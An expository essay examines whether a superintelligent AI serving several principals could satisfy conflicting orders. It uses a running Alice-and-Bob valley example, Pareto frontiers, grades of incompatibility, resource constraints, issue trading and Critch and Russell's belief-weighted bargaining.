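# Could a superintelligent servant satisfy everyone who commands it?

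## The question and the ideas it needs

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Much of the research on controlling one deals with a single commander, but several people, companies or governments might share command of the same system, and their orders might conflict. Writers on the subject call each commander a principal, a term from economics for someone on whose behalf another party acts. Some expect such a capable servant to nearly always find a course of action that suits all its principals. Others expect people to keep fighting over rank, power, places and values no matter how capable the servant becomes.

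Suppose two principals, Alice and Bob, govern a valley together and share one superintelligent servant. Alice orders it to dam the river because her town runs short of electricity every winter. Bob orders it to leave the river alone because he fishes there for salmon. The servant cannot obey both orders, but it might power Alice's town with heat from deep underground, so that she no longer needs the dam. If Alice instead wants the dam because her grandfather promised one and Bob's grandfather stopped it, no amount of electricity will satisfy her. Much of the dispute is about how often the servant could resolve a conflict by giving people what they want in another way, and how often what they want is itself incompatible.

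### What the case assumes

We assume here that the superintelligence has no aims of its own and carries out any order it can. That is a generous assumption. In *Servant of Many Masters*, a mathematical paper on machines with several owners, Critch and Russell (2017) warn that fitting an AI to the values of even one person is very difficult. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, is more confident. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he treats intelligence as a resource that people can steer through structured workflows, without needing an autonomous agent that has its own agenda.

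The servant is also far more capable than any human. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes a general AI that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and bring revolutionary advances across a very wide range of sectors. Such an AI would still not be omnipotent, because it could not carry out contradictory orders and the valley would still have only one river.

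Finally, neither Alice nor Bob outranks the other, whereas developers today test shared assistants with users who are ranked. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models instructions from several users at once. In one example, a chief executive tells the assistant to halt work on a new model while an engineer tells it to continue. The correct response is to follow the chief executive, because the user with higher authority takes priority. Even with that rule, nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3, the best model overall, fell from 94.2% to 91.2%. These scores measure how well a model applies a ranking, not whether a more capable model could have found work that satisfied both the executive and the engineer.

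### Feasible outcomes and the frontier

In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob jointly own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, so the second half is worth less than the first. The example's three divisions appear below with two other outcomes. In one, the robot cannot obey both owners and does nothing. The other is possible only if the robot can bake.

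| What the robot does | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the cake spoils | 0 | 0 |
| Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |
| Gives each of them half | 20 | 20 |
| Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Bakes a second cake and gives each of them one | 30 | 30 |

The feasible outcomes are the ones the robot can bring about. If it cannot bake, these are every row except the last. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Going from a spoiled cake to any of the three divisions is a Pareto improvement, but going from half each to a whole cake for Alice is not, because Bob loses 20. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible. With one cake, all three divisions are on it, including the two that leave somebody with nothing.

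A conflict is zero-sum when any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. Dividing the cake is exactly zero-sum if we count slices, but not quite if we count payoffs, because moving from half each to everything for Alice raises her payoff by 10 and lowers Bob's by 20. Alice and Bob are still directly opposed, because no move along the frontier benefits both.

So the frontier rules out waste but leaves the division open. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on the limits of giving machines a fixed set of values, describes how a system that has to act must pick one point on the frontier, whether by weighting the competing values, breaking the tie arbitrarily or asking people every time. In the cake example, the robot could give Alice's payoff weight *w* and Bob's weight 1 − *w*. A whole cake for Alice then scores 30*w*, half each scores 20, and a whole cake for Bob scores 30(1 −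 *w*). Half each scores highest when *w* is between one third and two thirds. Above that range Alice gets the whole cake, and below it Bob does. The division therefore depends on *w*, which the robot can't work out from facts about the cake.

Real bargaining often mixes shared and opposed interests. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) examined a negotiation game for language models in which every party receives a fallback score if the deal fails to meet the parties' minimum demands. All the players want to reach some acceptable deal. Once they reach one, the game becomes almost zero-sum, because nearly every acceptable deal is on the frontier, where one party can score higher only if another scores lower. Without the fallback rule, 705 of the 720 possible deals would lie on the frontier.

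### What greater capability adds

If the robot can also bake, it can still do everything it could before, because it can leave the oven off, so the new skill only adds to the feasible outcomes. The outcome it adds, a whole cake each, is a Pareto improvement on every other row of the table. The frontier shrinks to a single point, and *w* stops mattering as long as both owners have positive weight. The robot can now satisfy both owners, even though their conflict looked zero-sum. This depends on Alice not minding what Bob eats. If she wants more cake than Bob has, cake is a positional good for her, meaning that its value depends on having more of it than others, and baking a second cake for Bob doesn't help her.

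Economies can grow in the way the cake supply did. Bostrom and colleagues expect superintelligence to raise the limit on what the world can produce, much further and faster than in ordinary times. But people can also gain new options without more goods. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) describe an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and think they can either divide it or fight over it. They then notice that they could divide it in several ways. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one division gives each of them what they want. London and Mohseni build a bargaining model on this idea. In its extreme case, each party cares about only one of two parts, and dividing more finely doubles both payoffs. If both parties value the parts in the same proportions, finer division gains them nothing.

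London and Mohseni also prove a general result about two-player zero-sum games. Suppose one player splits an action into two more specific versions, each of which may turn out somewhat better or worse than the original for either player. Sometimes both players prefer the same version, so they choose it and both gain. When they prefer different versions, their combined payoff does not fall on average. Their expected combined payoff therefore rises above zero. A superintelligence could search for such versions far more thoroughly than Alice and Bob could. The proof requires the players to think it possible that their gains and losses are not perfectly opposed, which the rules of chess exclude. It guarantees some expected gain, but not the size of that gain or that any particular quarrel will produce one.

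Coordination alone can resolve some conflicts. In *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, from the textbook CORE Econ, two farmers, Anil and Bala, each choose between a mild method of pest control and a harsh one. If both choose the mild method they get 3 each, and if both choose the harsh one they get 2 each. A farmer who uses the harsh method while the other uses the mild one gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each does better with the harsh method whatever the other does, so if they act separately they end up with 2 each. A single servant working both farms could deliver 3 each. It would still have to refuse Anil if he ordered the outcome that gives him 4, because that is on the frontier too.

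Agreements can also add options. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the cake, still in its box, is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Critch and Russell point out that the robot could promise the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from sharing, although only one will get any cake. If both trusted a superintelligence's forecasts, they would no longer disagree about the color, and this gain would disappear.

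More options can also give people more to fight about. For example, people might start fighting over a galaxy once a servant can reach it. A more capable servant also lets Alice order things that Bob will hate and that neither of them had thought of before.

### How far capability might go

The most hopeful view is that capability removes nearly all conflict. Drexler (2018) comes closest to it in a conference talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, arguing that concerns that seem opposed can in many cases be compatible once people have far greater resources and can make agreements that would be impossible without strong AI. Drexler hopes for policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept, and thinks that fighting over resources in the South China Sea will look absurd once everyone foresees great abundance. The argument about resources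 relies on a bigger share adding little once the total has grown a thousandfold. In a later article with the same title, Drexler is more guarded, granting that a framework centred on resources captures only one side of a complex reality and that the value people place on power over others remains a problem.

A more modest view is that capability removes only conflicts over resources. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two kinds of values. Some conflict with others only because resources are scarce, and nobody objects to them except on grounds of cost. A rich enough world can satisfy many of these with a small fraction of its output. Other values are directly opposed, meaning that somebody wants them to fail, and Bostrom and colleagues offer no such assurance about those. It is not always obvious which kind of conflict is involved. They imagine a planner who cares a little about animals but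 allows factory farming because it keeps meat cheap. As the economy grows, the planner can afford to discourage factory farming, and good enough meat substitutes would end the conflict between diners and animal welfare altogether. Until then, that conflict could easily be mistaken for direct opposition.

The least hopeful view is that greater capability resolves the easy conflicts and leaves the ones that matter most. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the main argument for this view. People with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of satisfied desires both want to cure diseases. But if each had the power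 to pursue their ideal to the limit, the first might create a life of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider a poor life. Forethought suggests that the two eventually run out of improvements they both want, and that pursuing one ideal further then rules out the other.

Forethought does see much room for trade. One group could shape the Milky Way as it likes while another takes all the other reachable galaxies, and both might get nearly everything they want. Such deals work less well when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing and value each extra galaxy as much as the last. The pessimism also depends on the premise that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the possible value, which a reader may reject. Someone who thinks a comfortable, decent future is almost as good as the best one has much less to fear from the fork.

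The hopeful and the pessimistic writers sometimes use different standards. In Drexler's article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, good outcomes are those in which almost everyone is better off than today. Splitting a cake between Alice and Bob meets that standard if the cake would otherwise be spoiled, even if each of them ordered a whole one. A joint option, which satisfies every principal's order or aim at once, is harder to find. One can therefore believe that superintelligence could make nearly everyone better off and still doubt that it would end their quarrels.

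### Counting by number and by stakes

"Most conflicts" is also ambiguous, because it can mean most by number or most by stakes. Suppose Alice and Bob give 1,000 pairs of clashing orders and the superintelligence finds a joint option for 990 of them. It has resolved 99% of their conflicts by number. But if those 990 concern things like train timetables and matter 1 unit each, while the other ten concern things like who will govern the valley and matter 300 units each, it has resolved 990 of the 3,990 units at stake, or about a quarter.

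The number of orders depends on how finely people divide them, since "run the hospital" could be one order or several thousand. Stakes are even harder to count, because Alice and Bob have no common unit for comparing what they care about. One way around this is to measure each person's result against the best that person could have had. For example, half a cake gives Alice 20 out of a possible 30, or two thirds.

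A more capable servant finds more joint options, so the number of unresolved clashes may fall. But it also raises the best result Alice could get with sole command, so she may fall further short of it. Suppose she used to get 20 out of a possible 30 and now gets 200 out of a possible 1,000. She is ten times better off, but she has gone from two thirds of her best outcome to one fifth. Whether that counts as less conflict or more depends on whether she compares her result with what she used to get or with what she could get if Bob had no say.

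The clashes between Alice and Bob can take several forms:

- Their orders may contradict each other outright, as with the dam, or merely compete for the same land, labour or machines.
- Each may want a larger share of the same total, such as income or energy.
- Each may want to stand higher than the other.
- Each may want power over other people, or over the superintelligence itself.
- Both may claim something that exists only once, such as a holy place, a piece of ancestral land or a particular painting.
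- Either may have external preferences, which are preferences about how other people live or what they get.

In any of these cases, the superintelligence might also change what Alice and Bob believe or want until they no longer disagree.

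## Orders that contradict each other and orders that compete for the same means

Alice orders the servant to shut the valley's east gate at noon, and Bob orders it to leave the gate open at noon. No servant can do both. Alice also orders a new barn and Bob a new boathouse, but the valley has enough timber for only one of them. The servant can't build both without more timber. In everyday speech both pairs of orders conflict, but a more capable servant could help only with the second pair, where the problem is a shortage of timber.

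### When orders are inconsistent

Two statements are inconsistent when they cannot both be true. Orders are neither true nor false, so *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I* (Vranas 2008) starts from whether an agent satisfies, violates or avoids an order. A servant told "if it rains, close the shutters" satisfies the order by closing them in the rain, violates it by leaving them open in the rain, and avoids it if the weather stays dry. A set of orders is inconsistent if, in every possible course of events, the servant violates at least one of them. For orders with no "if" in them, this is the same as saying that no possible course of events satisfies them all.

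Conditional orders, though, can be impossible to satisfy together without conflicting. Suppose Alice says "if it rains, close the shutters" and Bob says "if it stays dry, leave them open". The servant can never satisfy both orders, because the weather can't be wet and dry at once, but the servant can close the shutters when it rains and leave them open when it doesn't.

Vranas also considers orders with the same condition and opposite instructions. An exam requires students to answer three of five questions. One rule says that anyone who answers both questions 1 and 2 must also answer question 3, and another says that they must not. A student can follow both rules by skipping question 1 or question 2. In the same way, if Alice says "any bridge you build must be stone" and Bob says "any bridge you build must not be stone", the servant can obey both by building no bridge. If either of them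 also orders a bridge, the three orders are inconsistent, although any two of them are compatible. Vranas points out that adding orders never removes an inconsistency, so someone must withdraw one of the three.

*Normative Inconsistency* (Payette 2017) sets out the philosopher G. H. von Wright's simpler idea that rules are consistent if people can follow all of them. Von Wright applied this to permissions too, and counted an order to do something as inconsistent with permission not to do it. A lawmaker shouldn't issue both, but if Alice orders the gate shut and Bob merely allows it to stay open, the servant can shut it without disobeying anyone.

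It also matters who gives the orders. In an example from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, which Vranas discusses, one sergeant orders a private to leave the room and another orders the private to stay. Hamblin thought this differed in kind from one sergeant ordering both, because the private could dismiss that sergeant's combined order as impossible. Vranas replies that the logical inconsistency is the same in both cases. That seems right, but Hamblin's difference still matters to a shared servant. If Alice contradicts herself, she has probably made a mistake and the servant can ask her what she meant, whereas if she and Bob contradict each other, both may mean exactly what they say.

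If they had a servant each, at least the servants would know what to do. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, distinguishes dilemmas that face one agent from conflicts between agents who each have a clear duty. Alice's servant would push the gate shut and Bob's would push it open, which might be bad for the gate, but neither would be in doubt about its orders. A shared servant has both orders. An argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* shows why it can't treat both as binding without giving something up:

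1. The servant must do A.
2. The servant must do B.
3. It cannot do both.
4. If it must do each of two things, it must do both.
5. If it must do something, it can do it.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 imply that the servant must do both, but premises 3 and 5 imply that it need not. Some philosophers reject 4, some reject 5, and others say that at least one of the duties isn't real. Our assumption that the servant carries out any order it can doesn't settle the matter, because it can carry out either order, just not both.

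### Consistent orders that still clash

Many orders clash without being inconsistent. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world, meaning a complete way things could have been, where people could obey all of them in all circumstances. Marcus asked whether people could obey the rules, rather than whether they do, to separate two kinds of failure. As Payette explains, people sometimes break rules because their will is weak, and sometimes because circumstances make it impossible to keep every rule. An obedient servant has no weakness of will, so only the second kind of failure applies to it.

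The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defence lawyer who has a duty to keep a client's confidences and a duty to tell the court if the client lies under oath. These duties conflict whenever a client lies. They are still consistent by Marcus's definition, because the lawyer could fulfil both in a possible world where clients don't lie, but this doesn't help a lawyer whose client has lied.

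By Marcus's definition, orders are consistent if there is some possible world in which they can all be obeyed, and a superintelligence might be able to bring such a world about. Suppose Alice orders the servant to report every mining injury to her in full, and Bob orders it to keep all the miners' medical details private. The two orders clash as soon as a miner gets hurt. If the servant can make the mine safe enough that nobody gets hurt, it never has to choose between them. But making the servant more capable won't help if no possible world lets it obey both orders, and even if one does, the servant still has to be able to bring that world about from the current one.

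Sometimes a servant only needs to plan ahead to satisfy everyone's orders. Payette describes how Hamblin pictured an agent's choices as a branching tree on which the rules forbid some moves. The agent is in a quandary when the rules forbid every move open to it. Some sets of rules never lead to a quandary, while others do unless the agent makes the right moves in the right order. For example, Alice might order the servant to cut the hay in the north meadow by the end of June, with no cattle on the grass while it works. Bob might order it to keep his cattle on the same meadow from the first of June. The servant can obey both orders by cutting the hay in May. If it waits until June, it can't, and the orders will seem to have been incompatible all along.

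### Four grades of incompatibility

Philosophers commonly separate what logic rules out from what the laws of nature rule out. For a servant that can invent and build things, it helps to add two weaker grades of impossibility, one for what nobody yet knows how to do and one for what takes too many resources. In each row below, the servant could carry out either order if the other didn't exist.

| Grade | Alice's order | Bob's order | The obstacle |
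|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Shut the gate at noon | Leave the gate open at noon | The orders contradict each other |
| Physical | Send a probe to the nearest star | Make sure the probe can always act on our messages within a day | A message at the speed of light takes over four years to get there |
| Technical | Grow wheat on the flood plain | Let the river cover the plain for a month every spring | No existing wheat survives a month under water |
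| Cost | Run a railway past the marsh to the coast | Leave the marsh undisturbed | The only other route is a tunnel that costs ten times the valley's yearly income |

Greater capability can remove only the last two. The servant might breed wheat that survives the flood, or learn to dig tunnels cheaply enough to make the railway affordable. It can't make a gate both open and shut or send a message faster than light. It could persuade Bob to drop his condition about the probe, but that would be changing the orders rather than carrying them out.

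People can be wrong about which grade a conflict belongs to. Something that looks physically impossible may only be beyond current engineering, and a superintelligence that understood physics better than we do could discover this. It could also discover that a conflict that looks technical is actually physical. For example, if plant chemistry rules out any wheat that could survive a month under water, the conflict over the flood plain was physical from the start. So we can't assume that the servant will eventually solve every conflict that looks technical today.

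The grades also apply to orders as Alice and Bob give them. If Alice only wants her goods to reach the coast, the servant may not need a railway. The next section discusses this possibility.

### The resource test

A simple inequality covers conflicts over means. Suppose Alice's order needs an amount *r*₁ of some resource, Bob's needs *r*₂, and the servant has *R* in total. If nothing else stands in the way, it can carry out both orders when

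*r*₁ + *r*₂ ≤ *R*.

Say Alice's hospital needs 60 megawatts of electricity, Bob's ironworks needs 70, and the valley generates 100. The two orders together need 130, so the servant can't carry out both. A more capable servant could reduce demand to 90 megawatts by redesigning the hospital to run on 40 and the ironworks to run on 50. Or it could increase supply by building another 30 megawatts of generation. It could also do some of each.

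The test has to hold for each scarce resource separately. Spare electricity won't help if both projects need the valley's only crane on the same afternoon. The test also has to count what the two orders require when carried out together, which can differ from the sum of what each requires alone. One tunnel carrying both a railway and a water main could cost much less than two tunnels, so two orders that seem to fail the test might pass it. One order can also make the other require more, as when dust from Bob's ironworks forces Alice's hospital to filter its air.

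The resource test also doesn't detect contradictions. Shutting a gate and leaving it open each take almost no effort, so *r*₁ + *r*₂ is tiny and the two orders pass the test easily. But they are impossible to carry out together, however large *R* is.

Where resources are the only problem, growth can make an enormous difference. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving everyone in the world a basic income of $40,000 a year. For 7.6 billion people, that comes to about $304 trillion, nearly four times the world's 2017 output of about $81 trillion. They calculate that if output grew by a factor of 50 to 75, depending on the measure used, the same income would take only 5% of the total, leaving 95% for everybody else's orders. Growth by that factor requires about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so this would take around two centuries at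 that pace, though probably far less with a superintelligence.

### "Enough" and "as much as possible"

That example depends on the income being fixed. Suppose instead that Alice orders enough electricity for every home in her town, and Bob orders enough for his fishing fleet. Then *r*₁ and *r*₂ stay the same while *R* grows, so the servant can eventually supply both and have electricity left over.

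Now suppose Alice orders as much electricity as possible for her town and Bob orders as much as possible for his fleet. Each order requires all the electricity, so *r*₁ and *r*₂ both equal *R*. The test becomes 2*R* ≤ *R*, which is false for any *R* above zero. If the servant increases the supply tenfold, both demands also increase tenfold. Orders for shares of the supply can conflict in the same way. If Alice and Bob each order 60% of the supply, the two orders together require 120% of it at any level of output.

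Two people who both want as much as possible would compete however large the supply was. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that humanity could eventually reach between a billion billion and a hundred billion billion stars. Alice and Bob could live out their lives without competing for any of them if each wanted only enough room for a comfortable city, but they would compete for every star if each wanted as many as possible.

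An order to maximise can conflict with even a modest one. If Alice wants as much electricity as possible for her town, a single lamp on Bob's jetty reduces what the town can get. She could avoid this by asking for as much as possible after the servant has met Bob's needs. The servant can carry out that order alongside any order from Bob for "enough" of something, provided it could fulfil Bob's order if his were the only one. Two governments that wanted to get along could therefore prevent many conflicts by saying how much is enough, though whether they would be content with that depends on what they want.

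Two orders to maximise don't always conflict. Alice might want the largest possible wheat harvest from her fields while Bob wants as many salmon as possible in the river. If the fields and the river don't affect each other, the servant can do its best with both. Some maximums have a ceiling. An order to vaccinate as many children as possible needs nothing more once every child is vaccinated, so with enough vaccine it works like an order for enough. One action can also be best for both principals, for example if clearing a landslide gives Alice the most farmland and Bob the most fish. The conflict arises when both orders draw on the same resource and neither has a ceiling within reach.

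### Wanting the same thing

Two principals can conflict even when they want the same thing. Kant jokes about this in *The Critique of Practical Reason*, where he argues that the desire for happiness can't serve as a universal law just because everybody has it. Francis I of France supposedly pledged to the Emperor Charles V, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also", when both wanted Milan. In Kant's view, people who all pursue their own happiness agree only in this way. Their aims may happen to fit together, but nothing ensures that they will.

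The joke works because "I want Milan" means something different depending on who says it. Francis wanted Francis to rule Milan, and Charles wanted Charles to rule it. A servant can check for this by replacing "I", "me" and "mine" with names before it compares two orders. Two orders to "give me Milan" then become "give Francis Milan" and "give Charles Milan", which contradict each other if each man insists on ruling alone. If Francis had wanted Charles to rule Milan, the same check would have shown that the two men agreed completely.

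Two of McConnell's examples show why it matters whether an order excludes the other person. In the first, Sally and Frank have each promised a daughter the same kind of doll for her birthday tomorrow, and the only shop in town that sells them has one left. In the resource test, each promise needs one doll and *R* is one. If the servant makes a second doll, both parents can keep their promises. In the second example, a moral theory tells everybody to do whatever best serves their own interests, and for each of two people that means gaining sole possession of the same piece of land. A second piece of land won't help, because each of them needs the other not to have the first. The requirement of sole possession is enough to make their orders inconsistent. A later section covers further difficulties with land.

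Orders can also mention the other principal. If Alice tells the servant to stop obeying Bob, then anything Bob orders from then on conflicts with her order, even a request for a cup of tea. By Vranas's definition, a conditional order such as "if Bob tells you to dig, don't dig" conflicts with nothing until Bob tells the servant to dig. The student in Vranas's exam could avoid the conflict by not answering both of the first two questions, but here Bob decides whether the condition comes true, so the servant can avoid the conflict only by keeping Bob from giving the order. Orders like these are usually part of a struggle for control of the servant, so finding a cleverer way to dig won't resolve the conflict.

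### How rare true contradictions are

An optimist can argue with some reason that orders rarely contradict each other outright, because most orders leave out a great deal. Vranas notes that "open that window" can mean opening it now or opening it sooner or later. If Alice says only "shut the gate" and Bob says only "open the gate", the servant could shut it at night and open it in the morning. A superintelligence would be very good at finding such gaps. Most pairs of orders are also about different subjects, so they will seldom contradict each other.

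McConnell presents the opposing argument that any moral theory that includes most of the duties we think people have will sometimes make those duties conflict, because so many people deal with each other so often. A theory could avoid this by demanding very little, such as that everyone stay silent and celibate. It could also avoid it in a world with only one person, or with people so scattered that they never met. The argument is persuasive, but it covers conflicts in general, including ones like the conflict over the doll. It shows that principals with busy lives will often get in each other's way, but not that their orders will often be contradictory, since a capable servant could resolve many of these conflicts by providing more of what people want, such as another doll.

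Still, a servant with many orders can face contradictions even if they are rare among pairs of orders, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of orders. If Alice and Bob each have 1,000 standing orders, there are a million ways to pair one of hers with one of his. If one pair in 100,000 is contradictory, the servant should expect about ten contradictions. It may also face groups of three or more orders, like the ones about the bridge, that are inconsistent even though every pair among them is consistent.

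Contradictions are also more common on questions that must have a single answer. The valley needs one rule about which side of the road to drive on and one date for its annual holiday. If Alice and Bob each choose independently from ten possible dates, they will choose different dates nine times out of ten. People who share a government constantly have to settle questions like these, and some matter far more than a holiday, such as who decides when they disagree.

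A more capable servant may even receive contradictory orders more often, because Alice can ask it for more. Her human staff could keep people from fishing in one pool for a week, and Bob could still fish in another. With a superintelligence, she could order that nobody ever fish anywhere in the river again, which contradicts any order from Bob to let people fish there.

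## Finding an option that serves every principal's aim

Alice's order that nobody ever fish in the river again contradicts any order from Bob to let people fish there. But she may want the ban only because the salmon are dying out. If so, the servant could stock a lake for Bob's anglers and leave the river alone, and both might be content. A servant can look for options like this in several ways. Some of these options give both principals everything they wanted, while others only give them more than they would get by splitting the difference.

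### Looking past the order to the aim

The classic example comes from the management writer Mary Parker Follett (1925), in *Constructive Conflict*. In a small room of the Harvard library, another reader wanted the window open and Follett wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. This satisfied them both, because the other reader only wanted more air and Follett only wanted to keep the north wind off her. *Getting to Yes*, a popular negotiation handbook, retold the story. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *To Mary Parker Follett an apology from a fan* (2021) argues that Follett deserves credit for much more of the modern method than this one anecdote.

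Follett called this integration, and contrasted it with domination, where one side wins, and compromise, where each side gives something up. Opening the window halfway would have been a compromise, giving one reader less air and the other some wind. Follett thought compromises tend not to last, because people who have given up part of what they wanted will later try to get the rest.

The method works because an aim usually allows more outcomes than an order does. A window can't be both open and shut, but there are many ways to get fresh air into the room without wind blowing on Follett. The two readers needed an empty room next door. A more capable servant could have managed without one, perhaps by putting a vent in the ceiling. Greater capability therefore makes it more likely that an outcome satisfying both aims is feasible.

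This method doesn't help when a principal's aim can be met only by carrying out the exact order. If the other reader had wanted that particular window open to annoy Follett, air from a vent would not have satisfied them. Follett granted that life contains tragedy and claimed only that people could often meet both sides' aims where they now compromise. Her evidence consists of anecdotes, which show that the method sometimes works but not how often.

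Aims also serve further aims. Alice wants a dam because she wants electricity, and she may want electricity because her town is cold in winter. Each step back gives the servant more options. If warmth is all she wants, thick insulation would do. But if she also hoped the electricity would attract a factory, the servant has gone back a step too far, because insulation doesn't meet that aim.

### Trading across issues

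When no option gives both principals everything they want, they may still gain if each gives way on something different. Suppose Alice and Bob both want control of the valley's quarry and its harbour. Alice values the quarry at 8 and the harbour at 2, and Bob values the quarry at 2 and the harbour at 8. Half the control of either place is worth half as much.

| Arrangement | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
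|---|---|---|
| They share both equally | 5 | 5 |
| Alice runs the quarry and Bob runs the harbour | 8 | 8 |
| Bob runs the quarry and Alice runs the harbour | 2 | 2 |
| Alice runs both | 10 | 0 |

Trading gives each of them 8 instead of 5. Unlike the readers in the library, neither gets everything, because each would also have liked the other 2. If both had ordered full control of everything, the trade would be much better than sharing, but it would not be a joint option.

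The gain depends on how much their priorities differ. If Alice valued the quarry at 6 and the harbour at 4, and Bob the reverse, trading would give them 6 each, only 1 more than sharing. If both valued the quarry at 8 and the harbour at 2, their payoffs would add up to 10 under every arrangement, so even a cleverer servant couldn't get both of them above 5 without adding something new to the bargain.

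Finding good trades gets harder as the number of issues grows. Five issues with five possible settings each allow 3,125 packages, and twenty such issues allow about 95 trillion. The issues can also affect each other, for example if the harbour is worth little without stone from the quarry to repair it. In *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025), a mediator asks the parties questions and searches as the answers come in, so nobody has to reveal all their private values at the start. A superintelligence should be extremely good at this kind of search, but it would still depend on the answers being true.

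### One thing that serves two aims

Sometimes the servant doesn't have to divide a resource, because one use of it serves both principals. Forethought calls the result a hybrid good. Its example is a disagreement between people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. They could split the resources and build separate societies, or use them all to build one society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. The shared society might satisfy both groups almost completely.

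A hybrid doesn't have to be perfect to be worthwhile. Suppose Alice wants as much fruit as possible from a hundred acres, and Bob wants as many nesting birds as possible there. If they divide the land equally, each gets about 50% of what the whole would have given them. An orchard of tall old trees with thick hedges might produce 70% of the maximum fruit and shelter 70% of the maximum number of birds. In general, a hybrid beats an equal division when it gives each side more than half of what sole use would give, and it can do this even when both sides want as much as possible.

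Forethought doubts that looking for one option that serves different aims will help people much in practice. If what Alice values and what Bob values are each best produced in a very specific way, one thing is unlikely to produce both well. Closely related aims can be especially hard to combine. Two people who both care about worship but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because both think that nobody can worship two gods at once.

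Greater capability could even make a hybrid less attractive. Suppose the servant learns to grow ten times as much fruit on land devoted to fruit, and to shelter ten times as many birds on land devoted to birds, but can only triple what the mixed orchard produces. The orchard now gives each side 21% of what sole use would give, down from 70%, so dividing the land becomes the better plan. Both principals are better off than before, but they no longer share the same land. Whether this happens depends on whether the servant's skill at combining uses keeps up with its skill at specialising, and there is no obvious reason to expect either outcome.

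### Differences over place, time and risk

People can also trade when they want the same kind of thing but differ about where or when they want it, or how much risk they will take. Forethought expects these differences to survive in a technologically mature society. Some groups might care especially about our solar system while others are just as happy with distant galaxies. In the valley, if Alice wants farmland within sight of her town and Bob wants farmland anywhere, the servant can give Alice the nearby fields and Bob a larger area further away.

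Both principals can also gain when one is more patient than the other. Suppose the valley will have 100 tonnes of grain this year and 100 next year. Bob values both years' grain equally, but Alice values a tonne next year at half a tonne now. If they split each harvest equally, Alice's share is worth 50 + 25 = 75 to her and Bob's is worth 100 to him. If Alice instead takes 90 tonnes this year and none next year, while Bob takes 10 this year and 100 next year, her share is worth 90 and his is worth 110, so both are better off without the servant growing any extra grain.

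Suppose Alice and Bob differ in their attitudes to risk, and the harvest is equally likely to be 60 or 140 tonnes. An even split gives each of them 30 or 70 tonnes, an average of 50. Alice fears a bad year and would rather have a guaranteed 45. Bob cares only about his average. If Alice gets 45 tonnes whatever the harvest, Bob gets 15 or 95, an average of 55, and both prefer this to the even split.

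If a superintelligence announced its prediction of the harvest before this last deal was made, the deal would be impossible. Once everyone knew the harvest would be 60 tonnes, Bob would no longer agree to guarantee Alice 45. The servant could avoid this by arranging the insurance before forecasting the harvest. Forethought points out that some risks may remain even for a very advanced society, such as the chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

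### Betting on different forecasts

Alice and Bob can also gain from disagreeing about what will happen. In Critch and Russell's example, they disagree about a cake's color, and each is 90% sure of being right. By their own estimates, a bet that gives the whole cake to whoever is right has an expected value of 27 for each, compared with 20 for sharing it.

A robot that gives each owner's payoff a fixed weight can't make this bet. Neither owner cares about the cake's color, so each division has the same weighted score whether the cake is red or green, and the robot makes the same division either way. The only exceptions are weights of exactly one third or two thirds, where two divisions tie and the robot could use the color to choose between them. Even then, one owner never gets more than half the cake, and so can't expect more than 20.

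Critch and Russell prove that the robot must instead change the weights as it learns. It multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal gave to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake turns out to be red, as Alice expected, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight. Anything above two thirds gives her the whole cake, as shown earlier, so the rule produces the bet they wanted.

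The rule also avoids bad bets. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, a red cake would raise Alice's share of the weight to 60%, and the robot would still divide the cake equally. Both of them are better off this way, because each would expect only 0.6 × 30 = 18 from a bet, which is less than an equal split is worth to them.

Small disagreements can add up, however. Suppose Alice and Bob share a long series of cakes and make the same 60% predictions for each one. After two red cakes in a row, Alice has 69% of the weight and gets all of the second cake. After ten, she has 98%. A principal who keeps predicting badly could agree to an arrangement that looks fair at the start and end up with almost no say in what the servant does.

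These gains depend on Alice and Bob continuing to disagree. Critch and Russell assume that each knows what the other believes and still keeps their own view. If both came to trust a superintelligence's forecast, the best policy would use fixed weights again. Forethought likewise expects people with superintelligent advice to make fewer trades based on different expectations. The same limit applies to contracts with conditional clauses. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), the set of best possible contracts is the same with or without such clauses when chance plays no part in the outcome.

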